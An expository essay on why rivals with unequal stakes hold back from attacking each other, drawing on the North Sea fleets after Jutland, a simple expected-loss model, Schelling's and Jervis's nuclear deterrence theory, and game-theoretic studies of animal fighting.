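# Mutual restraint and deterrence between rivals with asymmetric sunk costs

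## The problem and its terms: two battle fleets after Jutland

Mutual restraint means that two rivals could attack each other and neither does, with or without an agreement. It most needs explaining when the two have already fought without settling anything and each still holds something costly that it could not replace in time. Naval officers, economists and biologists have all worked on parts of the explanation, and the question has recently come up again for the states and companies competing to build advanced AI. Restraint is harder to explain when the rivals are unequal. Usually one has spent more than the other, depends more on what it bought, or could rebuild sooner.

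On the afternoon of 31 May 1916, the British Grand Fleet and the German High Sea Fleet met in the North Sea off Jutland, the mainland peninsula of Denmark, and they fought on and off until the early hours of 1 June. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the German commander since January, could not hope to beat the whole British fleet at once. He had come out to trap and destroy part of it, and he meant to do this repeatedly until the numbers were closer. But the British could read German naval signals, and Admiral John Jellicoe was already at sea with his whole force.

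The scouting squadrons met first, and two British battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns, built for speed at the expense of armour) blew up. A third blew up later. The German line then ran into Jellicoe's battleships, which lay across its path, and turned about. An hour later it ran into them and turned about again. To cover the second turn, Scheer sent his torpedo boats to attack the British, who turned away from the torpedoes. During the night he broke past the British rear and got home.

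The losses in the table come from *Jutland, Battle of* by the historian Michael Epkenhans (1914-1918-online, 2016), and the numbers of ships fit for immediate action come from *Jutland Part 6* (Naval Gazing, 2018). "Dreadnoughts" are the modern battleships, armed throughout with big guns, that had made all older battleships obsolete.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Warships present | 151 | 99 (Epkenhans counts 91) |
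| Dreadnought battleships | 28 | 16 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 5 |
| Ships sunk | 14 | 11 |
| Tonnage sunk | about 113,000 | 62,300 |
| Dead | 6,094 | 2,551 |
| Battleships ready at once afterwards | 23 | 10 |
| Battlecruisers ready at once afterwards | 4 | 0 |

Germany lost fewer ships and men than Britain, and its press claimed a victory. Yet Jellicoe reported on the evening of 2 June that his fleet was ready for sea at four hours' notice, according to the Admiralty's *Home Waters, Part VII* (1927), a confidential history that the British naval staff wrote for its own officers. Scheer's fleet was not ready until the middle of August, and two of his battlecruisers were still in dock then. Neither side had lost a dreadnought battleship. Counting dreadnoughts and battlecruisers together, the British had 37 ships in the battle to Germany's 21, a ratio of 1.76 to one. Afterwards it was 34 to 20,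 or 1.70 to one, and at that rate Scheer would have needed many more such battles to overcome the British advantage.

Jutland was an *indecisive contest*, a fight that ends with both sides still able to fight and the dispute unsettled. The British blockade of Germany was in place before the battle and continued after it, and on 2 June the Germans still had a fleet with which to challenge it. Naval Gazing counts the battle as a clear British victory because Britain kept control of the North Sea and maintained the blockade, which is fair as a verdict on the war.

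### What each fleet was for

Since 1914 Britain had used its navy to cut Germany off from the Atlantic. The Grand Fleet lay mostly at Scapa Flow, an anchorage in the Orkney Islands, where it could intercept ships leaving the North Sea by the north. Smaller ships stopped and searched merchantmen, with the battleships in support. Jellicoe did not have to fight to maintain the blockade. As long as his fleet remained the stronger, the blockade held and Britain could move food and troops by sea. To end the blockade, the High Sea Fleet had to beat the Grand Fleet, and it was too weak to do that in open battle.

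Defeat would therefore have been much worse for Britain than for Germany. Winston Churchill, who had been the minister in charge of the navy when the war began, later called Jellicoe the only man on either side "who could have lost the war in an afternoon" (quoted in The Conversation's account of the battle). The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, made a similar argument in a memorandum to Jellicoe's command in September 1916. It wrote that the British fleet was vital to the Allied cause, while the German fleet was "of secondary importance". Germany and its allies could survive its loss, so the Germans could risk it much more freely. Without the fleet, they would still have had the army that occupied Belgium and northern France.

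Rivals have *asymmetric stakes* when they differ in what they have invested, could lose or could win. In the North Sea, Britain had more to lose if its fleet was sunk, but it could also build more ships. Battleships took two to three years to build. The British Queen Elizabeth, begun in October 1912, was ready around the end of 1914. The German Bayern, the only new battleship to join Scheer between Jutland and August, took about two and a half years. Britain started a large emergency building programme in 1915, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Results and Effects of the Battle of Jutland* records, but even the rushed battlecruiser Repulse took about nineteen months. Neither navy could count on replacing a lost squadron before the war ended, and Germany was in the weaker position because its shipbuilding effort was smaller.

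Both countries had paid for most of these ships years before. That money was a *sunk cost*, which means money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Because the money was gone whether a battleship survived or sank, it gave an admiral no reason to sail or stay in port, and letting it decide would have been the sunk-cost fallacy. The relevant figure was the *replacement loss* (R), which is the price of rebuilding a lost asset plus what its owner forgoes until it is rebuilt. For Britain, the second part of R was much larger than the first. A new battle fleet would have been ruinously expensive, but the years without one would have been far worse, because Britain would have had no blockade and no safe crossing to France.

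The Kaiser and Scheer quarrelled over this sort of reckoning in November 1916. Two German submarines, U 20 and U 30, had run aground in fog on the Danish coast. U 30 got off. Scheer sent torpedo boats to rescue U 20, with a battlecruiser and a squadron of battleships to cover them. A British submarine hit two of the battleships, and the Germans could not free U 20 and had to blow it up. The Kaiser was angry and told Scheer that risking a squadron for one U-boat showed a lack of any sense of proportion and must not happen again. Scheer's memoir, *Germany's High Sea Fleet*, gives the reply he made at headquarters. He argued that nobody could work out beforehand whether the stakes in a naval operation were out of proportion, and that crews who expected to be abandoned would not take their boats out with the same spirit. Every U-boat now mattered so much, he said, that it was worth risking the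 whole available fleet to help one.

The Kaiser may have been thinking of the years it would take to replace two battleships rather than what they had cost. He and Scheer disagreed about R. Scheer had come to believe that Germany's future lay with submarines, so that a cheap boat could have a larger R than an expensive ship, and he persuaded the Kaiser.

### Caution before and after the battle

The documents from the time do not fit the popular account of either fleet after Jutland, in which the battle frightened both into staying at home. In The Conversation's version, Scheer decided afterwards not to risk another such encounter and did not try to engage the Grand Fleet again.

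Both navies were already cautious before Jutland. Most people in 1914 had expected a decisive action within weeks off Heligoland, the German island in the North Sea. Instead, according to 1914-1918-online, both navies went on the defensive for fear of losing important parts of their forces. On 30 September, Jellicoe (1914) telegraphed Churchill that the navy should keep its superiority in heavy ships and concentrate on strangling German trade. Churchill (1914) replied on 8 October about the submarine danger and about keeping the fleet safe during a "long and indefinite period of waiting for a general action".

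On 27 October, the dreadnought Audacious struck a mine off the north of Ireland and sank. Several other ships were in dock or had machinery trouble, which left the Grand Fleet with seventeen effective dreadnoughts against fifteen German ones, according to an article in The Spectator. Three days later Jellicoe wrote to the Admiralty to set out how he would fight. Mines and submarines had changed the conditions of battle, so he intended to seek a fleet action in the northern part of the North Sea, far from the German bases. If the German battle fleet turned away from him, he would assume that its commander was trying to lead him over mines and submarines, and he would not follow. The Admiralty approved on 7 November. Nineteen months later, at Jutland, the German line turned away from him twice, and Jellicoe did not chase it.

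The thin margin of October 1914 does not explain all of this by itself, because British caution became stricter after Jutland in 1916, when the margin had already grown. The Grand Fleet had 28 dreadnoughts in that battle against Germany's 16.

Scheer reported his conclusions from the battle to the Kaiser on 4 July 1916. He wrote that the fleet would be ready for action again by the middle of August and, with luck, could do the enemy severe damage. But he thought even the most successful fleet battle would not force England to make peace, because Germany's geographical position was too poor and Britain's material strength too great. He argued that Germany could win within a reasonable time only by using submarines against merchant shipping to crush the British economy.

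Scheer kept the promise on the night of 18 August, when he sailed to bombard Sunderland, on the English east coast, hoping to draw British ships over lines of waiting submarines. The British again had warning from signals intelligence, and the Grand Fleet came south. German submarines torpedoed and sank two of its light cruisers, and a British submarine damaged the battleship Westfalen. In the afternoon an airship reported British ships south of the High Sea Fleet. Scheer turned towards them, away from Jellicoe, and the two battle fleets never saw each other. Scheer later thought that without that report he might have joined battle at about four o'clock. He had supposedly sworn off battle after Jutland, yet eleven weeks later he came within a few hours of another one. He planned a similar operation for September but called it off because of the weather.

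According to the naval staff's historians, Jutland had no immediate effect on fleet strategy, and the turning point was 19 August, when the fleets did not exchange a shot. The airships and submarines around Jellicoe's fleet that day had alarmed him. On 24 August he told the Admiralty that he needed at least 87 destroyers to screen his ships against submarines. He had 86 on paper but could count on 70, because some were refitting and others were away. He did not want to take the fleet south again on such operations without more destroyers. The Admiralty answered that it had none to send.

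That deadlock produced the clearest statement of restraint on either side. On 13 September Jellicoe met the Admiralty's chief of war staff, Vice-Admiral Sir Henry Oliver, aboard Jellicoe's flagship, the Iron Duke. Ten days later the Admiralty ordered the big ships to stay north of the parallel of Horns Reef, at about 55°30' N, level with the Farne Islands off Northumberland. It allowed exceptions for an attempted invasion or "a really good opportunity" of bringing the Germans to action in daylight, in waters that did not greatly favour them.

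The rule left towns on England's east coast exposed. The fleet needed some 15 to 30 hours to reach German ships off the English coast from its northern bases, and the Admiralty now accepted that it could not protect the towns from short bombardments. The First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, had drafted a sharp rebuke to Jellicoe for dwelling on the harm the enemy could do and offering no ideas for harming the enemy in return, but he never sent it. Weapons and Warfare quotes the draft, along with a letter from Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers and was known for boldness. Beatty was, if anything, firmer than Jellicoe about avoiding risk, and recommended the proverb "When you are winning risk nothing".

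### How the sea became too dangerous

*Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Deterrence by punishment raises the expected loss until even success would not be worth it, while deterrence by denial lowers the expected gain by convincing the rival that the attempt will fail. In its memorandum of 23 September, the Admiralty gave both kinds of reason against sending the Grand Fleet south whenever the Germans moved. The fleet would run "great and increasing risks" from mines and submarines, probably for nothing, since German airships would see it coming in time for the German fleet to escape.

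The case against going south depended on the trip being both dangerous and futile. If it had only been dangerous, Jellicoe might have accepted losses for the sake of a decisive victory, as the exception for a really good opportunity allowed. A safe but futile trip would only have wasted some coal. The Admiralty was also concerned that repeated trips could wear down the British lead until the fleets were equal in number, at which point the Germans could risk the battle they had been avoiding.

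Scheer's July report relies much more on denial. He was confident that his ships could hurt the British, as they had just done, but he did not expect even a successful battle to make Britain give in. This helps explain why the High Sea Fleet was not out all the time, even though the Admiralty had reasoned that Germany could risk its fleet more freely because it had less to lose. Germany also had less to gain, at least from any battle it had a reasonable chance of surviving.

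Much of this deterrence came about without anyone making a threat. The men who laid German mines wanted to sink British ships, not to deter them. Small and comparatively cheap weapons, more than battleships, had closed half the North Sea to the most expensive ships afloat. Jellicoe also thought about deterrence as a deliberate policy. At the September conference he asked for constant cruiser patrols so that the Germans would realise how likely they were to meet British ships if they came out, which "would act as a deterrent against raids". For the same reason he wanted to base the battleships at Rosyth, further south on the Firth of Forth, or at least to send them there occasionally, so that the Germans could never be certain where they were.

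A test came within a month, on the evening of 18 October, when the Admiralty learned from German signals that Scheer was about to sail. It put the Grand Fleet at short notice for steam but kept it where it was. Scheer got as far as the waters east of the Dogger Bank, a large shoal in the middle of the North Sea, met no British surface ships and went home. The High Sea Fleet did not go to sea as a whole again until April 1918. By the end of 1916, each navy could have gone looking for the other, but neither was doing so. They had no agreement to hold back, and because the British order was secret, Scheer had to infer it from the way the British behaved.

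Fear of loss and a shortage of equipment may both explain the fleets' restraint after Jutland. The naval staff's historians leaned towards shortage, arguing that Scheer could not come out without submarines to scout for him and Jellicoe could not drive him back without destroyers. The two explanations are closely related, because the lack of a screen mattered only through the losses it would lead to. Scheer kept planning sorties against the English coast until early October, when the high command took away his submarines to attack merchant ships. He held back from then on because the odds had changed. His actions that August show little sign that Jutland had taught him a lasting lesson about the dangers of battle.

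### A fleet in being

Sailors already used the term "fleet in being" for a navy that exerts influence by continuing to exist. In 1690 Lord Torrington, who commanded the English fleet in the Channel, faced a stronger French fleet. He proposed to avoid battle until reinforcements reached him, unless conditions were very favourable. The government ordered him to fight, and he lost off Beachy Head. He later said in his defence that he had always held that the French would not dare to attempt an invasion while England had "a fleet in being".

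The naval historian Julian Corbett developed the phrase "fleet in being" into a theory in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911). He pointed out that in wartime usually nobody commands the sea. A navy too weak to win command can still dispute it by refusing a decisive battle while remaining able to strike, so that the stronger navy cannot safely use the sea for its own purposes. Corbett insisted that the weaker fleet be active enough for its enemy to reckon with an attack, so a fleet that stayed inactive in harbour did not meet his definition.

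The High Sea Fleet after October 1916 is a doubtful case by Corbett's standard, because it hardly interfered with the blockade. It did, however, tie up many British ships. While the Admiralty was telling Jellicoe that it had no destroyers to spare, it was also promising to keep sending him new ones until he had a hundred. Meanwhile it had to escort the supplies for more than 350,000 men in Egypt, Salonika and Mesopotamia, and the troopships that brought some 30,000 men a month from Canada. Light cruisers in the Adriatic were also short of protection. Destroyers waiting at Scapa Flow or Rosyth in case Scheer came out could not hunt submarines in the Channel.

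Scheer also claimed that, because of his fleet, the British did not dare to attack the German coast and destroy the U-boats at their bases. He was a defeated admiral defending his life's work, so he had reason to exaggerate. But the British orders support his main point, since they kept the big ships well away from the waters where the submarines were based.

But a standoff of this kind need not suit both sides equally. The Grand Fleet was getting what it wanted by lying at anchor, so Beatty could safely follow his proverb. While the High Sea Fleet stayed at anchor, the blockade was starving Germany month by month.

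### Where the fighting went

Germany responded by trying to bypass the British fleet instead of beating it. The submarines that the high command took from Scheer in October 1916 went back to attacking merchant ships, at first under rules that required them to stop and search a ship before sinking it. From February 1917 they sank ships without warning. The campaign came close to starving Britain, according to Naval Gazing, but it also brought the United States into the war, which Germany then lost.

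The stalemate between the battle fleets was only one cause of Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany had first tried it in 1915 and had given it up under American pressure. In the summer of 1916 the Chancellor was still resisting a second attempt, but his position weakened after the end of August, when Field Marshal Hindenburg and General Ludendorff, who were more sympathetic to the idea, took over the army command. Scheer did link the stalemate directly to the submarines in his report of 4 July, where he recommended using them because a fleet battle could not decide the war. The term "restraint" is therefore accurate only for the battleships. The two countries were still trying to ruin each other by other means, and merchant crews and hungry civilians suffered more and more as a result.

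In the autumn of 1917 eleven German capital ships went to the Baltic and helped take the Gulf of Riga from the Russians, who were much weaker at sea. In April 1918 Scheer returned to his original idea of catching a British detachment by itself. He took the whole fleet into the North Sea to attack a convoy between Britain and Norway and the dreadnoughts escorting it. He had limited his signals so strictly that the British learned of the operation only after he had sailed. But the German staff had the wrong day for the convoy, so the fleet found no ships, and the Grand Fleet put out too late to catch it. After two years of restraint, both sides were still willing to fight on good terms, and on this occasion a staff officer's mistake did as much as deterrence to prevent a battle.

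In late October 1918, with the war nearly lost, Scheer ordered a last attack towards the Thames. Germany was about to lose the use of its ships whether they fought or not, so their replacement loss had fallen close to nothing and there was little reason left to spare them. But the crews still risked losing their lives in a war that was ending. They refused to raise anchor, and their mutiny spread to Kiel and brought down the German Empire within about two weeks.

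## How the prospect of loss holds both sides back

By the end of 1916 the admirals on both sides of the North Sea were weighing what they might gain from a battle against what they might lose. The calculation below does the same with invented figures. Nobody could have measured the real ones for the Grand Fleet, so it is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter and whether each encourages or discourages an attack. It also shows that a valuable asset, which usually keeps its owner from attacking, can become the reason for an attack.

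### Attack or wait

A side can attack now or wait. If it attacks, it has a chance p of winning a prize worth V, and it loses c in fuel, ammunition and lives whether or not it wins. It also has a chance q of losing an asset, such as a fleet, that costs R to replace. On average, attacking is worth pV − c − qR.

If the side waits, it spends nothing and wins nothing, but its rival may attack. The side puts the chance of that at a. If the attack comes, the side loses the asset with chance q′ (read "q prime"). Waiting is therefore worth −aq′R on average, and the side holds back when that is at least as good as attacking. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for restraint:

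pV − c ≤ (q − aq′)R

The left side is the expected gain from fighting, not counting the asset. The right side is the replacement loss multiplied by the added risk to the asset from attacking. Only the added risk counts because the asset would not be completely safe at home either. The asset's original cost is not part of the condition. Restraint is mutual only if the condition holds for both rivals, whose figures may be very unequal.

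Suppose V is 100, p is 0.5 and c is 10, so the expected gain from fighting is 40. Suppose also that R is 200, q is 0.4 and q′ is 0.6. If the side sees a one-in-ten chance that its rival will attack (a = 0.1), the extra danger is 0.4 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.34, and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.34 × 200 = 68. Since 40 is less than 68, the side holds back.

As a rises, waiting becomes more dangerous. At a = 1/3 the right side has fallen to 40, and above that point the side attacks. Its prize, its weapons and its asset are all as they were, and it has changed its mind only about its rival. A larger replacement loss makes the side more patient, but only up to a limit:

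| Replacement loss (R) | The side attacks once a exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Larger still | a figure approaching 0.67 |

Above a = 2/3 the extra danger is negative, which means the asset is safer if its owner attacks. A larger R then encourages attack instead of deterring it. At a = 0.8, attacking beats waiting by 56 when R is 200 and by 72 when R is 400.

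This reversal depends on a *first-strike advantage*, the gain from attacking before the rival does. Here it is the difference between q′, the side's 60% chance of losing its asset if the rival strikes, and q, its 40% chance if it strikes first. Because a cannot exceed 1, the extra danger could never be negative if q′ were no larger than q, and the owner of a precious asset would never attack because of its value.

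In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis found both situations in Europe in the summer of 1914. The armies believed that whoever moved first could break deep into enemy territory and disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so each had a reason to hurry. The navies saw no such advantage in moving first. Churchill had boasted that if the German ships did not come out to fight, the British would dig them out "like rats in a hole", but everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made this impossible. If a fleet in harbour has a q′ of only 0.1 and the other figures are unchanged, the right side of the condition is 60 even when the owner is certain that an attack is coming, so the fleet stays where it is.

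Jervis added that the pressure to strike first depends on where a weapon is vulnerable. Unprotected missiles and many bombers are easy to destroy at their bases, so their owner has to use them before the enemy strikes. A bomber that is vulnerable only after take-off creates no such pressure.

The condition so far gives continued peace a value of zero. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis later objected that the standard formula compares striking first with striking second and neglects how well a state expects to do without a war. Giving peace a value G adds (1 − a)G to the right side. In the example, a contented side with G at 40 holds back until a reaches 1/2. A side that is losing under peace, with G at −40, attacks even at a = 0.1. Blockaded Germany was in something like that position after Jutland, but its battleships had too poor a chance of winning for an attack to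 be worthwhile.

### Where the fear of attack comes from

The calculation treats a as fixed, but the rival is facing the same choice. If it suspects that the other side is about to attack, it has more reason to attack first, which gives the other side more reason to suspect it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such suspicions can reinforce each other until two sides that both prefer peace go to war. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. One of his examples was an armed householder and an armed burglar, each of whom may shoot for fear that the other will.

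Schelling gave two players a choice between attacking and refraining. If both refrain, each gets 1, and if both attack, each gets 0. A player who attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. Each player would therefore refrain if it were sure the other would too. Schelling then gave each player a known chance of attacking against its own interest, whether through irrationality, by accident, or because the payoffs don't match what it wants.

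When that chance is 0.2 for each player, refraining is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both refrain. When it is 0.8 for each, refraining is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The players switch from refraining to attacking when the chance reaches 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. With these payoffs, that threshold is 0.5.

Schelling set out to find a multiplier, in which each round of suspicion adds a little to the danger, but his calculation did not produce one. The players' fears add nothing to the original risk of an accident below the limit, but above it both players are certain to attack. One unreliable player is enough to cause this. If one player has a 0.8 chance of attacking irrationally and the other 0.2, the steadier player attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one expects this and attacks too. Schelling did get a gradual build-up when he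 assumed that people shoot from nerves instead of calculation, with each side's nervousness raising the other's. Leaders in a real crisis may well act from both nerves and calculation.

The model implies that a side can make itself safer by becoming worse at surprise attacks. If its surprise attacks succeed only half the time, their value drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. It can then tolerate a less reliable rival without feeling it has to strike first, and the rival knows this. Schelling recommended that a side in this position reduce its own capacity for surprise where the rival can see it, or even pay to improve the rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other cannot afford it.

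Jervis thought it hard to find even one war in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to peace on the old terms. States usually fight because they want something, and he thought theorists of surprise attack had paid too little attention to what they wanted. But he accepted the theorists' reasoning for enormously destructive wars. It is difficult to see how such a war could begin unless one side thinks it is coming anyway and would rather strike first than second.

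### Forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear weapons raise R beyond anything in naval history because they put whole cities at risk. But a high R is not enough to keep the peace. If a surprise attack could destroy all of the enemy's missiles, the attacker's cities would be fairly safe and the victim's would not. If q is 0.1, q′ is 0.9 and R is 10,000, with V, p and c as before, each side attacks as soon as it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. If instead enough missiles survive any attack to destroy the attacker's cities, q and q′ are both close to 1. With both at 1, a side has to be more than 99% sure that the other will attack before striking first makes sense.

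Schelling illustrated the difference with gunfighters. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a strong reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would gain by drawing early. He concluded that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Strategists call weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate *second-strike forces*.

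On this reasoning, protecting missiles is more useful than protecting people. Nobody can hide a city like Chicago or put it in a concrete shelter. If a defence forces the enemy to triple the size of an attack on the city, the enemy may only build a larger attacking force. The same improvement around missile sites can make a successful first strike much harder. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

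Schelling used similar arithmetic to question whether fewer weapons always mean less danger. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs slightly more than 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If the country has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs more than 2,400. With larger forces on both sides, it is harder to cheat on an arms agreement by enough to matter, and neither side has to panic if it falls a little behind. Schelling called this greatly simplified and did not offer it as a case for arms races.

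Submarines armed with missiles came closest to what Schelling wanted, provided that both sides had them and neither could find the other's. The US Navy was working urgently on ways to detect submarines, and Schelling thought Americans should support the work while hoping that the problem had no solution.

Another reason Jervis preferred submarines is that each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A submarine's missiles are of little use for hunting other submarines, whereas land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so when one side builds more of them, for whatever reason, the other becomes less safe. Staying out of anti-submarine warfare also lets a state show that it has no plans for a first strike. Jervis noted that this is difficult in practice, because a navy has to study detection to know whether its own submarines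 are safe, and it needs anti-submarine ships to protect merchant shipping in an ordinary war.

When fear of retaliation restrains both sides, a state's defences can threaten its rival, because a state that could shield its own cities could attack without that fear. Jervis cites this as one reason for the American-Soviet treaty that limited missile defences.

### Smaller fights under a stable balance

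If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight in other ways. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this the *stability-instability paradox*. A state that would be destroyed in turn cannot credibly threaten all-out war over a border raid, so nuclear weapons may do little to prevent raids. In the condition, q is zero for a small conventional fight that cannot spread, so R drops out, however large it is, and the fight goes ahead whenever the prize is worth the trouble.

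Jervis replied that fights do spread, and that statesmen know it. If a raid promises a net gain of 4 and the cities at stake have an R of 10,000, any chance of escalation above 1 in 2,500 makes the raid a bad bet. This risk can deter the raider without anyone threatening a deliberate nuclear attack, because the raider fears that events will get out of control. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and according to Jervis this convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to let continue. Too much safety would therefore be a problem, because leaders who thought that crises could never get out of hand would have less reason to avoid them.

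Statistical studies of the stability-instability paradox disagree. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared pairs of nuclear-armed states and found that a shift from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, a study of nuclear-armed pairs from 1950 to 2001, reached a similar conclusion. States that could threaten another's existence were more willing to use force against it, and that ability did not deter attacks.

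On the other side, E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* calls the evidence very flimsy. It relies partly on Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), which found that two nuclear-armed states are neither more nor less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and do not differ significantly in smaller conflicts. Earlier work had estimated that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict where only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They think this happens because states widen their ambitions once they have the bomb.

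These results conflict less than they seem to. Bell and Miller compared nuclear pairs with non-nuclear pairs, while Trager compared nuclear pairs with each other. If secure nuclear pairs fight more small conflicts and insecure ones fight fewer, the average for all nuclear pairs could be close to that for non-nuclear pairs. But few states have ever had nuclear weapons, so a handful of conflict-prone pairs can shift any of these estimates.

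India and Pakistan are one such pair. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) describes their clash of 7 to 10 May 2025 as among the most intense in decades. It followed a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir that India quickly attributed to groups based in Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* uses the episode to introduce students to the paradox, and the outbreak fits Snyder's account. The end of the fighting after four days would also fit Jervis's, but a single crisis cannot show which of them was right.

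### Why most animals stop short of killing

Biologists have also had to explain restraint. Red deer stags carry antlers that could do serious damage, yet they settle many of their disputes by roaring, walking side by side and pushing. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limited their aggression so as not to endanger the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed instead that restraint serves the interests of each individual. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace how this explanation developed over fifty years.

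The paper introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a way of behaving that natural selection will preserve once nearly every member of a population has it. For this to hold, a rare newcomer with a different strategy must do no better against the established strategy than the established strategy does against itself. If both do equally well against the established strategy, it must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

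The best-known example is the Hawk-Dove game, which many people wrongly credit to the 1973 paper. Two equally matched animals compete for something that raises the winner's reproductive success by V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, while a Dove displays and gives way if its opponent attacks. An injury lowers reproductive success by C. The table gives the average result for the animal named on the left.

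| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If V is greater than C, a Hawk does better than a Dove against either opponent, and every animal ends up fighting. If C is greater, neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone Hawk among Doves takes every prize and a lone Dove among Hawks avoids the injuries. The two strategies do equally well when animals play Hawk with probability V/C.

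With V at 40 and C at 100, animals play Hawk 40% of the time, two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, and each animal averages 12. If more severe injuries raise C to 400, animals play Hawk only 10% of the time, two Hawks meet in 1% of contests, and the average rises to 18. More dangerous weapons leave everyone better off in this model because fights decline faster than injuries worsen. The average is still below the 20 that the animals would get if they were all Doves.

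Maynard Smith and Price had relied on a different strategy, which they called "retaliator". A retaliator begins with harmless display and fights dangerously only if its opponent does so first. The idea seems to have come from Cold War theories of deterrence. Price, who was not primarily a biologist, had a contract for a book about the Cold War that he never finished. In 1968 he sent Nature a manuscript on antlers and combat. The journal rejected it as too long, but it impressed Maynard Smith, who had reviewed it. In their joint paper, the two men ran a computer contest among five strategies, including "mouse" and "bully", and concluded that retaliator was stable, though other researchers soon questioned the numbers.

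The risk of retaliation would explain why a stag doesn't stab a rival that could stab back, but not why some animals regularly kill each other. In 1990 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued that fatal fighting should evolve when the prize is worth a lot compared with the reproduction an animal can expect afterwards. An animal with a long life ahead can give up one mate and look for another, but an animal with no other chance to mate has no future reproduction to protect by backing down.

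Honeybee queens are the extreme case. When several young queens emerge in a colony, at most one can inherit it, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously over the females in the fig where they hatch, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. Weapons likewise differ. Horns and antlers in many species have become large and conspicuous, suited to display and pushing, while a queen's sting and a fig wasp's jaws have stayed efficient at killing.

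Leimar and McNamara conclude from this evidence that threats of retaliation are not the crucial factor. Restraint is better explained by what an animal can still expect from the rest of its life, which determines how much it could lose in a fight. Leimar is judging a theory that he helped to build, but the queens and the wasps do count heavily against retaliation as a general explanation, because they fight opponents fully able to strike back.

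The condition for restraint applies to both animal fights and nuclear deterrence. An animal's R is the future reproduction it would lose by dying. When R is close to zero, so is the right side of the condition, whatever the opponent can do in return. Retaliation works by raising q, the chance of losing the asset after attacking, so it has no effect on a rival with nothing left to lose. R varies enormously between animal species, which accounts for much of the difference in how they fight. Nuclear-armed states all have a great deal to lose, so the outcome between them depends more on whether the victim of a first strike could still hit back.

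### What the contests have measured

Even among animals that habitually kill their rivals, the value of the prize affects how fiercely they fight. Liu and Hao (2019), in *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, studied *Anastatus disparis*, a small wasp whose females mate only once. They put four males in a dish for three hours with either a virgin female or an already mated one, which was worth nothing to them. With a virgin present, about 70% of the males were injured and 35% were severely injured, usually losing at least two legs. With a mated female, about 18% were severely injured.

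The males did not adjust perfectly. They fought harder over a mated female than with no female present, perhaps because they needed several failed courtships to learn that she would not mate. When the researchers hid the female so that the males could detect her only by scent, it made no difference whether she had mated, since a side can respond only to the value it perceives.

Natural selection may even favour animals that overestimate the value of what they are fighting over. Dugatkin and Dugatkin (2011), in *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, simulated fights over food among animals that judged its value correctly, too high or too low. In all 360 runs, each starting from an even mixture of strategies, a strategy that overestimated the food's value took over the population. But losers gave up at most three-quarters of the food they had already eaten, and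 none of them died. Overestimating the prize does little harm when R is low, so the result may not carry over to fights that can destroy something irreplaceable.

The broadest recent test is a meta-analysis by Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* They expected animals whose contests are dangerous to assess their opponents most carefully, since a weaker animal could then leave before it got hurt. The alternative is for each animal to fight until it reaches its own limit, whoever the opponent is.

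The researchers used contest length to distinguish whether animals assess each other's strength or each fight to their own limit. In both cases, a stronger loser should last longer. If animals assess each other, a stronger winner should also shorten the contest, because the loser sees early that it is beaten. If each fights to its own limit, the winner's strength should make no difference. The researchers collected 80 correlations between contest length and traits such as size, half for winners and half for losers, from 36 species. They classed 22 species as having high-cost contests, in which rivals use weapons on each other, and 14 as having low-cost ones.

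The result was the opposite of the prediction. In the high-cost species, stronger losers held out longer and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, so on average these animals fought to their own limits. The low-cost species had no common pattern. Five appeared to size up the opponent, five fought to their own limits, and four did neither. Dangerous weapons had apparently not made animals more careful about whom they fought.

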